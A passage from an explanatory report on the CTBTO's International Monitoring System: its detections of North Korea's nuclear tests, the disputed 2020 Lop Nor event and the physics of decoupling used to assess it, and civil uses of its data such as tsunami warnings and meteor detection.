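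Between 7 and 9 April the station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, collected three samples that contained both xenon-133 and xenon-131m. The station at Ussuriysk in Russia collected two weaker ones on 12 and 13 April. Neither station had recorded such a combination of isotopes before. The ratio of the two isotopes also gave a rough date for the fission, because xenon-131m becomes more abundant relative to xenon-133 as the mixture ages, though a full calculation must include the xenon that forms as other fission products decay. CTBTO (2013) reported that the ratio was consistent with fission more than 50 days earlier. It also cautioned that a reactor could have produced the gas under certain conditions, and its staff were still working to rule out other sources when it announced the find on 23 April.

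To find out where the gas had come from, researchers ran weather models backwards from the stations. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2018), in *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test*, used 57 measurements, many showing little or no xenon, from four stations. They divided the map into squares. For each square, they calculated the pattern of releases from there that would best reproduce the measurements, and scored the fit. They repeated this with 51 versions of the weather to see how far errors in the wind data could change the answer.

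Two regions fitted the xenon-133 readings, one around Punggye-ri and the other near the border between China and Mongolia. The border region became the more likely source when De Meutter and colleagues gave more weight to weak readings, which may come from civilian reactors and isotope plants, and the test site did when they relied mainly on strong readings. The xenon-131m readings favoured only the test site. The researchers attribute the match with the border region partly to background xenon from civilian sources.

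The case that North Korea tested a nuclear device is convincing because the wind calculations agree with other, independent evidence. The seismic waves came from a site within one of the two possible source regions, and the isotopes gave a matching date. The wind calculations alone would not have proved that a test took place.

The gas probably escaped about seven weeks after the explosion. *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System* concludes that there must have been more than one release to explain all the readings, and that each release was equivalent to about 1 to 10 percent of the xenon from a ten-kiloton explosion. Workers opening a tunnel or a fall in air pressure could have caused the releases. Either way, the detection depended on an event that the CTBTO could neither predict nor cause. The isotope ratios did not show whether the device used uranium or plutonium.

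Takasaki detected xenon again after the January 2016 test, in five consecutive samples taken about six weeks later. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test*, found that a release from Punggye-ri could explain the samples and that no single civilian source with normal emissions could. But the samples contained only xenon-133. The station could not have detected the expected amount of xenon-131m, so its absence was not evidence against a test. Without it, though, the researchers could not use isotope ratios to distinguish a test from a civilian source. Takasaki had also recorded six episodes of high xenon-133 in 2015, when North Korea did not test. CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016) called the radionuclide evidence inconclusive.

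Even counting 2016 as a success, the network found xenon after only three of the six tests. Six tests at one site are too few to check the National Research Council's estimate that it would find xenon at least half the time, but they confirm that a government can't count on xenon to prove an explosion was nuclear. The network found none after the 2017 test, although it had more xenon systems than in 2006 and the explosion was far larger.

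### The largest test and the collapse that followed

The explosion of 3 September 2017 was far bigger than the other five. The first automatic detection used 36 seismic stations and gave a magnitude of 5.8, which further analysis raised to 6.1. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) lists 131 seismic stations, two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station in the reviewed bulletin.

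Eight and a half minutes after the explosion, the network recorded a second event in about the same place. Its magnitude was about 4.1, two units lower than the explosion's and roughly the same as that of the 2006 nuclear test. The CTBTO nevertheless said within days that it was not an explosion. By April 2018 analysts had also recorded more than 30 smaller aftershocks near the site, and the evidence increasingly suggested that the second event was rock collapsing into the cavity left by the explosion. The stations detected no radioactivity from the test, the collapse or the aftershocks, although a collapse might be expected to open paths for gas.

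North Korea said it had exploded a hydrogen bomb. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, refused to guess whether that was true, according to Reuters' *CTBTO says North Korea nuclear test 'much larger' than previous events* (2017). Seismic waves carry information about an explosion's energy but not about the bomb's design.

Even the energy was very uncertain. NORSAR's *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017) estimated 120 kilotons, eight times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, from a magnitude of 5.8. South Korea's earthquake centre announced a magnitude of 5.7, according to Reuters' *North Korea nuclear test* (2017). With the usual slope of 0.75, NORSAR's result implies a constant of about 4.24, between the values for Kazakhstan and Nevada. The next table combines the three magnitudes with the three constants.

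| Magnitude | Yield with Kazakhstan's constant (4.45) | Yield with NORSAR's implied constant (4.24) | Yield with Nevada's constant (4.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 (South Korea) | 46 kt | 88 kt | 160 kt |
| 5.8 (NORSAR; IDC's first estimate) | 63 kt | 120 kt | 215 kt |
| 6.1 (IDC's revised estimate) | 160 kt | 300 kt | 540 kt |

The highest figure is nearly twelve times the lowest. The table somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because agencies measure magnitude differently and a constant that suits one agency's scale may not suit another's. But the yields are still hard to estimate, because seismologists calibrated the formula for Kazakhstan with Soviet tests, and North Korea has not given outsiders reliable yields for its own tests.

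Comparing two tests at the same site avoids most of the problem with the constant, but not the problem of depth. The 2017 test was one unit larger on the IDC's magnitude scale than the September 2016 test. Its yield was about 22 times as great if North Korea buried the larger device deeper, as other testers usually did, or ten times as great if the depths were the same.

### What the Secretariat told governments

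The Secretariat sent states the raw data as they arrived and then briefed delegates in person, usually on the same day. In September 2016 the explosion came at 00:30 UTC and the briefing began eight hours later, at 10:30 Vienna time, according to CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016). In 2006 the Secretariat gave two briefings in the first five days and another on 10 November, after analysts had studied the xenon. In 2009 it gave the first briefing on the morning of the test and updated states the next day and again three days later.

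The CTBTO described the tests cautiously. Its first statement in 2017 called the explosion an "unusual seismic event", and by 7 September it was describing the signals as consistent with a man-made explosion. It added that only airborne radioactivity could justify classifying the explosion as nuclear, and that the decision lay with the member states and their NDCs. It also reported conflicting evidence. In 2009, for example, it told states that the signals had clear characteristics of an explosion but some that resembled an earthquake's, according to its *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test* (2009).

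The head of the organization could still condemn the tests, because North Korea had announced them. Zerbo told the member states in 2017, "I condemn the announced nuclear test" (CTBTO's *Remarks by the Executive Secretary at the Resumed Forty-Eighth Session* (2017)). By saying "announced", he relied on North Korea's own statement instead of giving a technical verdict. In January 2016 the Commission's chair, Cristian Istrate of Romania, also avoided giving a verdict by using the phrase "If confirmed".

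The Secretariat was less cautious in 2022, when it referred to "all six of North Korea's nuclear tests" (CTBTO (2022)), although by the standard it set in 2017 it had never confirmed most of them as nuclear. Few governments would object, since nobody seriously doubts that North Korea has nuclear weapons. But in a disputed case, such a change of wording could look as if the Secretariat were judging whether a test had taken place, which the treaty leaves to states.

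Some states did their own analysis. In 2013 scientists at Geoscience Australia located the explosion using both IMS and national stations, according to *Current topics*, from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. States depended more on the shared network to detect radioactivity. The CTBTO says it was the only organization to detect any from the 2013 test.

The UN Security Council did not wait for radioactive evidence before condemning the tests. In Resolution 1718, it called the 2006 test "a clear threat to international peace and security". Within three days of the 2013 test, its members had called it a grave violation of that resolution and two later ones, which demanded that North Korea stop testing. About ten weeks later, the CTBTO announced that it had detected radioactive xenon. This could strengthen the scientific record, but it came too late to affect the Council's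 first response.

The Council also did not need to decide whether North Korea had broken the CTBT, because North Korea had not signed the treaty and the Council's own resolutions already prohibited it from testing. The IMS data confirmed the location, time and size of the explosions, while the claim that they were nuclear came from North Korea's announcements.

### Why these tests were a favourable trial

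The six tests are strong evidence that the network can detect and locate an underground explosion of about a kiloton in hard rock, and that the Secretariat can get the results to states quickly. They are much weaker evidence of how well the network would perform against a government trying to hide a test.

All six tests were well above the network's detection limit, which was about magnitude 3.4 for Asia in 2007. Even the 2006 test, at magnitude 4.1, produced waves about five times as high as those from an event at the limit, and the 2017 test's waves were 500 times as high. North Korea wanted other governments to know about its tests, so it had little reason to reduce their signals.

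After 2006, analysts could also compare new recordings from the site with those of earlier tests. Bobrov, Kitov and Rozhkov (2013), in *Waveform cross correlation for seismic monitoring of underground nuclear explosions*, report that this lowers the detection limit there to between magnitude 2.5 and 3.0. The comparison also corrected a small error in the IDC's bulletin, which had placed the 2009 test on the wrong side of the 2006 one. The corrected estimate put it about two kilometres west of the first test, and satellite images supported this. Analysts would have no earlier recordings to compare with a tester's first explosion at a new site.

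The political conditions were also unusually easy. No signatory had to accuse another, and North Korea readily admitted to testing, so governments with little ability to analyse the data could accept its announcements. The tests therefore provided almost no evidence about what states would do if the accused government denied testing and its allies interpreted the recordings differently.

A claim about May 2010, still contested, comes closer to those conditions. *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea* argues that North Korea secretly tested a small device on 11 May, based on radioactive particles collected in Okinawa and later xenon readings. The particles included barium-140 and lanthanum-140, which could have come from fission gases that escaped soon after an explosion. But laboratories that remeasured the filters did not report cerium-141, which such gases should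 also produce, and seismic stations did not detect a test.

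## The disputed event of June 2020 near Lop Nor

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, the site in western China where the country tested nuclear weapons until 1996. North Korea had announced its nuclear tests, so nobody had to prove them, but China denied the accusation. The public evidence was a faint signal at one of the network's stations in Kazakhstan.

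### The accusation and two statements from Vienna

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation on 6 February at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired the day before. DiNanno, who had earlier criticized the CTBTO's finances in a commentary for the Hudson Institute, also said that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments the year before. On 11 February China's foreign ministry called the new accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for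 American testing.

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the technical details on 17 February. Station PS23, at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC, and Yeaw placed its source about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nor. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". He would not say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings. Six days later in Geneva, he spoke more cautiously of a "probable explosion", according to Newsday, and said the signal did not look like a typical mining blast.

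Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, responded to each of the first two American speeches on the same day. The table compares the statements published on 6 February (CTBTO, 2026) and 17 February (CTBTO, 2026).

| | 6 February | 17 February |
|---|---|---|
| What the network recorded | No event "consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test | Two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart |
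| What it can do at about 500 tonnes and above | Detect nuclear tests | Identify events consistent with nuclear tests |
| Conclusion | More detailed analysis had not changed the finding | These data alone could not establish the cause with confidence |

The two statements are hard to reconcile, because if the data could not establish the cause, a nuclear test remained possible. In the meantime, the first statement had given some support to China's denial. Rodgers and Bermudez found no seismic event at the site in public databases, and they quoted the first statement to support that result in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

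Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, considers the change unexplained and suspects some contact between Washington and the Secretariat. A simpler explanation may be that the accusation of 6 February gave a date but apparently no time of day, and analysts can easily miss a signal this weak unless they know when to look.

If no other station recorded the event clearly, it would not have qualified for the IDC's ordinary lists. PS23 is an array, so under the IDC's event definition criteria a P wave recorded there counts for at most 1.8 points and a later wave for at most 1.5. The event would therefore have had at most 3.3 points, below the 3.55 required for an automatic list and the 4.6 required for the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB).

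### What independent analysts found

NORSAR, Norway's NDC, published its analysis on 19 February. NORSAR found a small signal from the Lop Nor region at the alleged time, with P waves that were strong compared with the S waves. An explosion can produce this pattern, but so can an earthquake, especially when analysts have only one good station. Earthquakes send out stronger waves in some directions than in others, and a single station may lie where the S waves are weak. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told Brumfiel that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence".

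The location was also uncertain. With one station, analysts have to locate the source from the direction of the wave and a distance estimated from the time between the P and S arrivals. At 720 kilometres, a five-degree error in direction moves the estimated source by about 60 kilometres. Floyd's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts both more than 100 kilometres from the test site. The events could therefore have happened at the same place, possibly the test site, but the coordinates are not evidence that they happened there.

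The strongest public case against China is in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, which the German foreign policy institute SWP published in August 2026. It suggests that the second signal came from an underground cavity collapsing after a nuclear explosion. But a collapse would have to happen where the explosion did, and the coordinates put the two signals in different places. If the coordinates are too rough to rule out a collapse, they are also too rough to place the explosion under the test site. SWP says national stations also recorded the event, but does not identify them. It calls the evidence inconclusive but says Germany should take the accusation seriously.

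Kitov searched the IMS recordings with cross-correlation, which looks for signals resembling those of earlier events. The signals used as templates came from 76 events in the REB. Because news reports gave only a date, the search covered 21 to 23 June 2020, over an area from 38 to 45 degrees north and 84 to 93 degrees east. It produced 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, whereas the REB listed one in the area for the three days.

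Twenty of the 30 events occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which Kitov takes as a sign that most came from mines and other industry. The alleged test also falls within these hours. No analyst has checked the 30 events, and the study does not connect any of them with the American claim. It does not rule out a test either. The templates came from REB events in 2003 or later, after China's acknowledged tests had ended, and at regional distances a template works only for events within several kilometres of the original. In most cases the method also needs signals at more than one station, so it could easily miss an event that only PS23 recorded well.

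The one event in the REB was a magnitude 3.87 shock at 10:38 UTC, 80 minutes after the alleged test. It is probably the magnitude 4.1 earthquake, about 200 kilometres from Lop Nor, that Rodgers and Bermudez found in the US Geological Survey's records. Neither study describes it as a likely nuclear test.

Rodgers and Bermudez, who work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, also compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. Two images three months apart are weak evidence against a test, however, because a small test deep in a tunnel might not disturb the surface, and China could have used another part of the very large site.

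### What the 500-tonne threshold means

The network recorded the event, although any estimate that ignores muffling puts it far below 500 tonnes. Floyd's second statement was more accurate than the first, because the 500-tonne threshold is the size at which the network can identify a possible test, and stations can detect much smaller events.

Floyd did not explain how the CTBTO arrived at 500 tonnes. The figure is close to the National Research Council's worldwide estimate of 560 tons for rock that carries waves poorly, but the council's estimate for Asia, in rock like that at Lop Nor, was only about 90 tons. So 500 tonnes looks like a cautious figure for the whole world and is probably too high for western China.

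Even so, the IDC's standard methods miss many small events there. Kitov counted more than 5,000 REB events in and around the region between 2003 and 2025 and estimated that the list is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0. A magnitude 2.75 event produces waves about one-eighteenth as large as those from a magnitude 4.0 event.

Analysts can do better near a known test site, where they can use recordings of past explosions as templates. Liang cites a 2020 report in which Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory say such templates may allow the network to detect new explosions of a few tonnes or less. Lop Nor should be a good candidate because China carried out ten documented tests there between 1990 and 1996, with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5, according to Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). But a match would be persuasive only if the new event were close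 to one of the old ones, and nobody has published such a match for June 2020.

### How a cavity muffles an explosion

American officials say the signal was small because China used decoupling, or firing the device in a large underground cavity. When a device sits tightly in rock, the explosion crushes and permanently deforms the surrounding rock, which produces strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it pushes on the walls, so the pressure is low enough for the rock to spring back. Much less of the energy then leaves as seismic waves.

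The cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the yield to keep the pressure the same. Kitov gives a radius of about 20 metres for one kiloton. A 220-tonne explosion would then need a radius of

20 × 0.22^(1/3) ≈ 12 metres,

or about 7,000 cubic metres of excavated rock. That is a substantial project, but a country that already digs test tunnels could manage it. A ten-kiloton explosion would need a radius of 43 metres, which is much harder to dig and keep standing.

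Both superpowers tried decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a cavity to muffle its seismic signal, during the Cold War. The United States fired its Sterling test in a salt dome in Mississippi, and the Soviet Union used a cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had left at Azgir. Kitov says seismologists outside the Soviet Union did not detect the Azgir test. The largest recorded reduction in seismic signal is a factor of 70, in salt. Liang cites the National Research Council's 2012 study for a factor of 20 to 40 in rock. Experiments with chemical explosives in tunnel-shaped cavities achieved a factor of only 5 to 10.

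It is unclear whether China could have used salt. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nor suitable because it is a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. A salt lake does not necessarily have the thick underground salt that a large cavity requires. The factors for rock are therefore the better guide.

### How large the explosion could have been

Suppose the event was an explosion in hard rock like that of eastern Kazakhstan. The standard relation between magnitude and yield then gives

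log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −2.27,

so Y is about 0.0054 kilotons, or roughly 5 tonnes. If a cavity reduced the signal, the actual yield was larger by the same factor. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a slope of 1.0, which the National Research Council prefers for events this small.

| Where the device was | Reduction in signal | Yield, slope 0.75 | Yield, slope 1.0 |
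|---|---|---|---|
| Tightly in hard rock | None | 5 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 times | 27 to 54 tonnes | 100 to 200 tonnes |
| Large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 times | 110 to 220 tonnes | 400 to 800 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 times | 380 tonnes | 1,400 tonnes |

The published estimates for an unmuffled explosion fall within or near this range. Osugi gives NORSAR's estimate as 3 to 15 tonnes. According to SpaceWar, Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament that the event was a 10-tonne nuclear explosion, or the equivalent of 5 tonnes of conventional explosive.

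None of these figures is reliable. Seismologists fitted the formula to much larger tests, mostly of a kiloton or more, and for an event this small, the choice of slope alone changes the estimated yield almost fourfold. The magnitude is also uncertain because it depends on weak waves that crossed the crust's complicated rock. With the lower slope, a magnitude error of 0.3 would change the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5.

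The calculation also cannot show what caused the event, because the formula would give a yield for an earthquake's magnitude too. SWP nearly overlooks this when it multiplies 10 tonnes by 20 to 40 and argues that the resulting 200 to 400 tonnes strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. But the multiplication already assumes that someone fired a device in a cavity to hide it. Without that assumption, the signal fits a chemical explosion of a few tonnes or a very small earthquake.

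The size of any test affects how much China might have gained from it. Liang, citing the 2012 study, writes that tests below 100 tonnes help mainly with warhead safety and simple low-yield devices, while larger ones of up to a kiloton could help to improve designs. A tester could not know in advance exactly how well a cavity would muffle the explosion, which adds to the risk of getting caught.

### Talks, but no new recordings

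No state appears to have published further technical evidence since February. On 9 March, according to UNITED24 Media, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence agencies believed China had conducted a series of very small tests in recent years. This widened the accusation but gave outsiders no new evidence to check. China has not publicly offered an alternative explanation that SWP finds convincing. Recordings from seismometers closer to Lop Nor could help settle the matter. No one has announced finding radioactive traces of the event, but a well-sealed test might have released none.

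The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Washington and Beijing had discussed the accusation in confidential talks, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). *WSJ*, a summary by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва, adds that the Americans pressed for answers, the Chinese denied testing, and the two sides agreed to meet again in October. They were discussing new verification methods and ways to reduce risks.

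China first raised the idea that it and the United States visit each other's nuclear facilities, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), which cites a CNN report. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) says the discussions also covered test sites but remained preliminary and informal. China's interest is notable because, according to SWP, it had declined an earlier American invitation to the Nevada site. A visit now would probably reveal little about 2020 unless the visitors could choose where to go and take samples. It could do more to reassure both sides about current work, particularly if the visitors left seismometers behind. Yeaw complained in February that China had refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nor as the United States allows near its Nevada site.

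The United States is also trying to improve its own detection. On 30 September, it set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to help recognize decoupled tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (Singh, 2026).

### Did the system work?

There is a good case that the monitoring system worked. Negotiators designed the network around a reference explosion of one kiloton, and it recorded an event whose waves matched those of a tightly buried explosion 50 to 200 times smaller. The station that recorded it was outside China, so Beijing could not switch it off. Because other countries had the data as well as the United States, NORSAR could examine the American claim within days and show that it was stronger than the public evidence justified. The Secretariat reported what the network had recorded and left the judgment to states, as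 the treaty requires.

The opposing argument is that the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and the system could not determine whether one had taken place. Stone (2026), in *Alleged Chinese nuclear blast may reignite testing*, also treats the event as a sign of the limits on monitoring small tests. If China did test, it has faced no collective response. But it also has no way to disprove a false accusation, which can still help those who want the United States to resume testing.

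Floyd blamed the gap partly on the treaty not being in force, since an inspection might have resolved the dispute. This is only partly convincing, because the United States made its specific accusation more than five and a half years after the event, when the xenon-133 and argon-37 that inspectors would look for had decayed away. Longer-lived fission products would remain in the rock, but inspectors would have to know where to drill. An inspection area can cover at most 1,000 square kilometres, and a circle of that size is only about 36 kilometres across, too small to include both points that Floyd gave.

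Osugi suggests that advance notice of large chemical explosions could also have prevented the suspicion. But the treaty's voluntary notices cover explosions of 300 tonnes or more, and a chemical blast of about 5 tonnes could have produced this signal. More seismic stations near Lop Nor would have been more useful, because they could have determined the location and measured the waves from several directions. Sharing the PS23 recordings showed how weak the public evidence was, but it could not make up for the lack of other recordings.

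## Tsunami warnings, science and other civil uses

Nearly everything the network records is unrelated to nuclear tests. Its stations pick up earthquakes, eruptions, meteors and whale calls, which interest many people outside treaty enforcement. For years the member states kept almost all of these recordings to themselves. In *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015), Randy Bell, then director of the IDC, recalled an early concern that the data "were for test monitoring purposes only". The member states changed their minds after a disaster in the Indian Ocean.

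### The 2004 tsunami

On 26 December 2004 a magnitude 9.1 earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed more than 200,000 people. CTBTO's *Northern Sumatra Earthquake and the Subsequent Tsunami on 26 December 2004* (2005) reported that 78 of its stations recorded the earthquake. The IDC's first automatic list came out about two hours after the earthquake, when the waves had already struck the nearest coasts. Indonesia and Thailand were among seven countries in the region whose NDCs were receiving data. India, which the tsunami also hit hard, could not receive any because it had not signed the treaty.

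Faster data alone would not have saved many people. The CTBTO pointed out that a reliable alarm also requires a quick estimate of how the fault moved, pressure sensors that detect the wave itself, and a way to reach officials who can act. The network provided none of these, and the Indian Ocean had no regional warning system.

In the same statement, the CTBTO said the data were confidential and belonged to the States Signatories. The signatories had discussed civil uses at workshops in London, Berlin and Sopron, with little result. Their main concession, in 2002, was to release old seismic data to the International Seismological Centre, a non-governmental organization in Britain. On 4 March 2005, less than ten weeks after the tsunami, they agreed to send live data to warning centres on a trial basis. According to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for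 Tsunami Warning*, this was the first time the CTBTO had shared current data beyond the signatories.

The trial began with centres in Australia, Hawaii, Japan and Malaysia. The centres said the data helped them recognize dangerous earthquakes and issue warnings sooner, and the Commission approved regular sharing in November 2006 (CTBTO, 2006). Japan signed the first formal agreement on 11 August 2008, according to CTBTO's *New tsunami arrangements*. Cuba and Peru joined in 2025, bringing the total to 23 centres in 22 signatory countries (CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning*).

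### What a warning centre receives

Tsunami warning centres need live recordings because the IDC's first event list, which now takes about an hour, comes too late. A centre fills in a form naming the stations and channels it wants, and the IDC forwards the data automatically as it arrives in Vienna. In 2015 the CTBTO said that recordings reached the centres an average of 30 seconds after they were made. About 100 stations were contributing then, compared with 164 seismic and hydroacoustic stations now.

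As with suspected nuclear tests, the CTBTO leaves the judgment to national authorities. The centre's staff combine these recordings with data from other networks and decide whether to issue a warning.

The CTBTO's *Standard Agreement on the Provision of Data for Tsunami Warning Purposes* (2007) sets strict conditions. The data are free, but the Commission does not guarantee their quality or timeliness, and its verification work takes priority. A warning centre must have UNESCO's approval and may use the data only for tsunami warnings. It may not pass the data on, and its scientists need written permission to publish them in recognizable form. Data from auxiliary seismic stations also require the host state's consent.

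The tsunami-warning agreement lasts only until the treaty enters into force, which is the CTBTO's main political goal. The States Parties may then decide whether to continue the agreement.

The standard agreement covers seismic and hydroacoustic data but not infrasound. Necmioglu, Aliaga and colleagues argue in *The 15th anniversary of the "Tsunami Agreement" between UNESCO and CTBTO* that the broader agreement between the two organizations covers infrasound too. They work for UNESCO's oceanographic commission and want warning agencies that also monitor volcanoes to receive it. They cite the January 2022 eruption of the Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai volcano, which caused a tsunami without a large earthquake to signal it. They add that hydroacoustic data can show how far along its length a fault has broken.

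The Japan Weather Association has explored using the infrasound that a tsunami makes as it moves the sea surface up and down. In water of depth h, a tsunami travels at about √(gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a depth of 4,000 metres this is about 200 metres per second, so the wave takes about 84 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres. Sound in air covers the same distance in about 49 minutes. The 35 minutes gained would be valuable only if an infrasound station were in the right place and analysts could recognize the signal.

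### How much time the data save

The CTBTO says its data give warning centres "up to three minutes" of extra time, so three minutes is the best case. It made the claim after the Chilean earthquake of February 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Contributes Data to Post-Earthquake Tsunami Warning*. It repeated the claim after the Japanese earthquake of March 2011 (CTBTO) and still makes it on its website. The CTBTO doesn't explain in any of these statements how it measured the gain.

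Outside experts support the more modest claim that the data are useful. Christa von Hillebrandt-Andrade, who chaired the Caribbean warning system, said in 2015 that the data could complement local and regional stations and make estimates of an earthquake's size and position faster and more accurate. The benefit is probably greatest for countries with few seismometers of their own, unlike Japan, whose earthquake warning system uses more than 4,000.

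In 2011 about 20 IMS stations sent data to seven warning centres. Japan's meteorological agency issued its first tsunami warning about three minutes after the Tohoku earthquake. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii issued its own after eight and a half minutes, based on a Japanese magnitude estimate of just under 8. The true magnitude was at least 9.0. After 27 minutes, the Hawaiian centre used slower waves that had reached more distant stations to work out that the magnitude was at least 8.8. Hawaii began evacuating its coast a little over two hours after the earthquake, and the first waves arrived almost five hours after the evacuation began.

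The Japanese agency took longer to obtain a similar magnitude. *First Results of the 2011 Off the Pacific Coast of Tohoku Earthquake* reports that it calculated 8.8 from overseas recordings at 17:30 local time, two hours and 44 minutes after the earthquake. The agency had already raised its warnings based on sea-level measurements, so it did not use the new figure to update them. In both countries, the main delay was in recognizing how large the earthquake was, and faster transmission can do little to shorten that delay. CTBTO's *Civil and scientific applications* says Japanese authorities found IMS data helpful that day, but these timings suggest the data were of limited help.

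A magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka, Russia, on 29 July 2025 caused the same difficulty. The table combines the Russian timeline in *Tsunami 30.07.2025 Kamchatka* with the International Tsunami Information Center's *PTWS Post-event Brief* (2025).

| Time after the earthquake | What happened | Magnitude used |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | Russia declared a tsunami warning | 7.0 |
| 10 minutes | The Pacific centre warned of possible waves on Russian and Japanese coasts within 300 km | 8.0 |
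| 14 minutes | Russia finished sending out its messages | 7.0 |
| 38 minutes | Instruments began to record the tsunami | |

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake releases about 16 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.0 one, so the early messages again greatly underestimated the earthquake's energy. The Pacific centre later raised its figure to 8.7 (National Weather Service's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025)). Russia's warning still came 32 minutes before its instruments recorded the first waves. Neither timeline separates IMS data from other networks' data, so the case does not test the three-minute claim.

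### Fukushima, meteors and a lost submarine

The 2011 tsunami also wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, and all four of the network's technologies recorded some part of the disaster. Hydroacoustic stations detected the breaking of the Earth's crust and the tsunami, according to CTBTO's *One year after Fukushima*. Infrasound stations picked up explosions at the plant. Radionuclide stations then tracked the radioactive material around the world and helped establish its composition and concentration. A reactor accident releases many of the same isotopes as a nuclear explosion, so the stations needed no new equipment.

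The stations have also detected caesium-137 from forest fires. Oleson explains that the trees had absorbed it after the 1986 Chernobyl accident and released it when they burned. The finding is useful to environmental scientists, and it gives test-ban analysts another source to rule out before they suspect a nuclear test.

On 15 February 2013, three days after North Korea's third nuclear test, a large meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia. It was the biggest event the infrasound network had recorded. Analysts realized early that the source was probably a meteor because the direction of the sound kept changing at the nearest stations, as it would for a moving object. Infrasound takes about 40 hours to circle the Earth, and detectors in Alaska recorded the signal three times.

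Much smaller meteors are harder to detect. The fireball study by Clemente and colleagues used cameras that can usually fix a fireball's path to about 100 metres and its timing to a tenth of a second. The researchers first linked 23 fireballs to infrasound signals, then excluded three weak, distant ones, including one 491 kilometres away, because simulations of the sound's path did not match the recordings well enough. That left confirmed signals for 14 of the 260 fireballs near the Australian station and six of the 36 near the Californian one.

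The 20 confirmed fireballs ranged in energy from about 17 kilograms to 18 tonnes of TNT. Half of the signals seemed to come from the shock wave along the fireball's path and half from the object breaking up. These were small sources high in the atmosphere, so the low detection rate does not mean that the network would miss most explosions. The CTBTO can use fireballs with accurately known positions to check its infrasound stations without setting off explosives.

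Hydroacoustic stations helped in the search for the *ARA San Juan*, an Argentine submarine that disappeared in November 2017 with 44 people on board. Stations at Ascension Island and the Crozet Islands had recorded an unusual underwater signal from near the submarine's last known position. Searchers found the wreck a year later.

Earthquake research is the most obvious scientific use, but the IDC's bulletins do not always suit it. *Low-magnitude seismic activity between the Kamchatka July 20 and July 29, 2025* (Kitov, 2026) covers the ten days between a magnitude 7.4 earthquake off Kamchatka and the magnitude 8.8 one. The REB lists 640 events for that period and shows a quiet zone of about 300 by 250 kilometres. Many of the larger earthquake's aftershocks were later concentrated at the zone's north-eastern edge. Cross-correlation found smaller events where the REB had none.

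Only 18 of the 640 events had reliable depths. When the depth of a shallow event is very uncertain, the IDC places it at the surface, which can also shift its position on the map. This does little harm in test-ban work, where the question is whether an event could have been shallow, but it is a serious problem for studying the shape of a fault.

### How scientists get the data

Researchers who do not work for an NDC can apply for data through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre, which the CTBTO runs for outside institutions. They submit a proposal naming the data they need and, if the CTBTO approves it, sign a contract and receive the data free of charge. According to the CTBTO, 28 contracts were active in December 2025, with 60 users in 13 countries.

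These figures support the complaint that access is too narrow. More than 2,100 people took part in the CTBTO's science conference in September 2025, 35 times the number with access under these contracts. The restrictions also make published results harder to check. Contract holders are not allowed to share the raw data, so a sceptical colleague needs a separate contract or access through an NDC.

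The number of contracts understates how much research uses the network. States had about 2,000 authorized users in 2025, many of them at universities and research institutes. At the 2025 conference, scientists from Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center were due to present work that used the IMS to study glaciers in the Tien Shan mountains (The Astana Times' *World Nears Record Nuclear Test Hiatus, Says CTBTO Head at Vienna Conference* (2025)). The International Seismological Centre also uses the REB. Access is worst for scientists in countries that have no NDC or have not signed the treaty.

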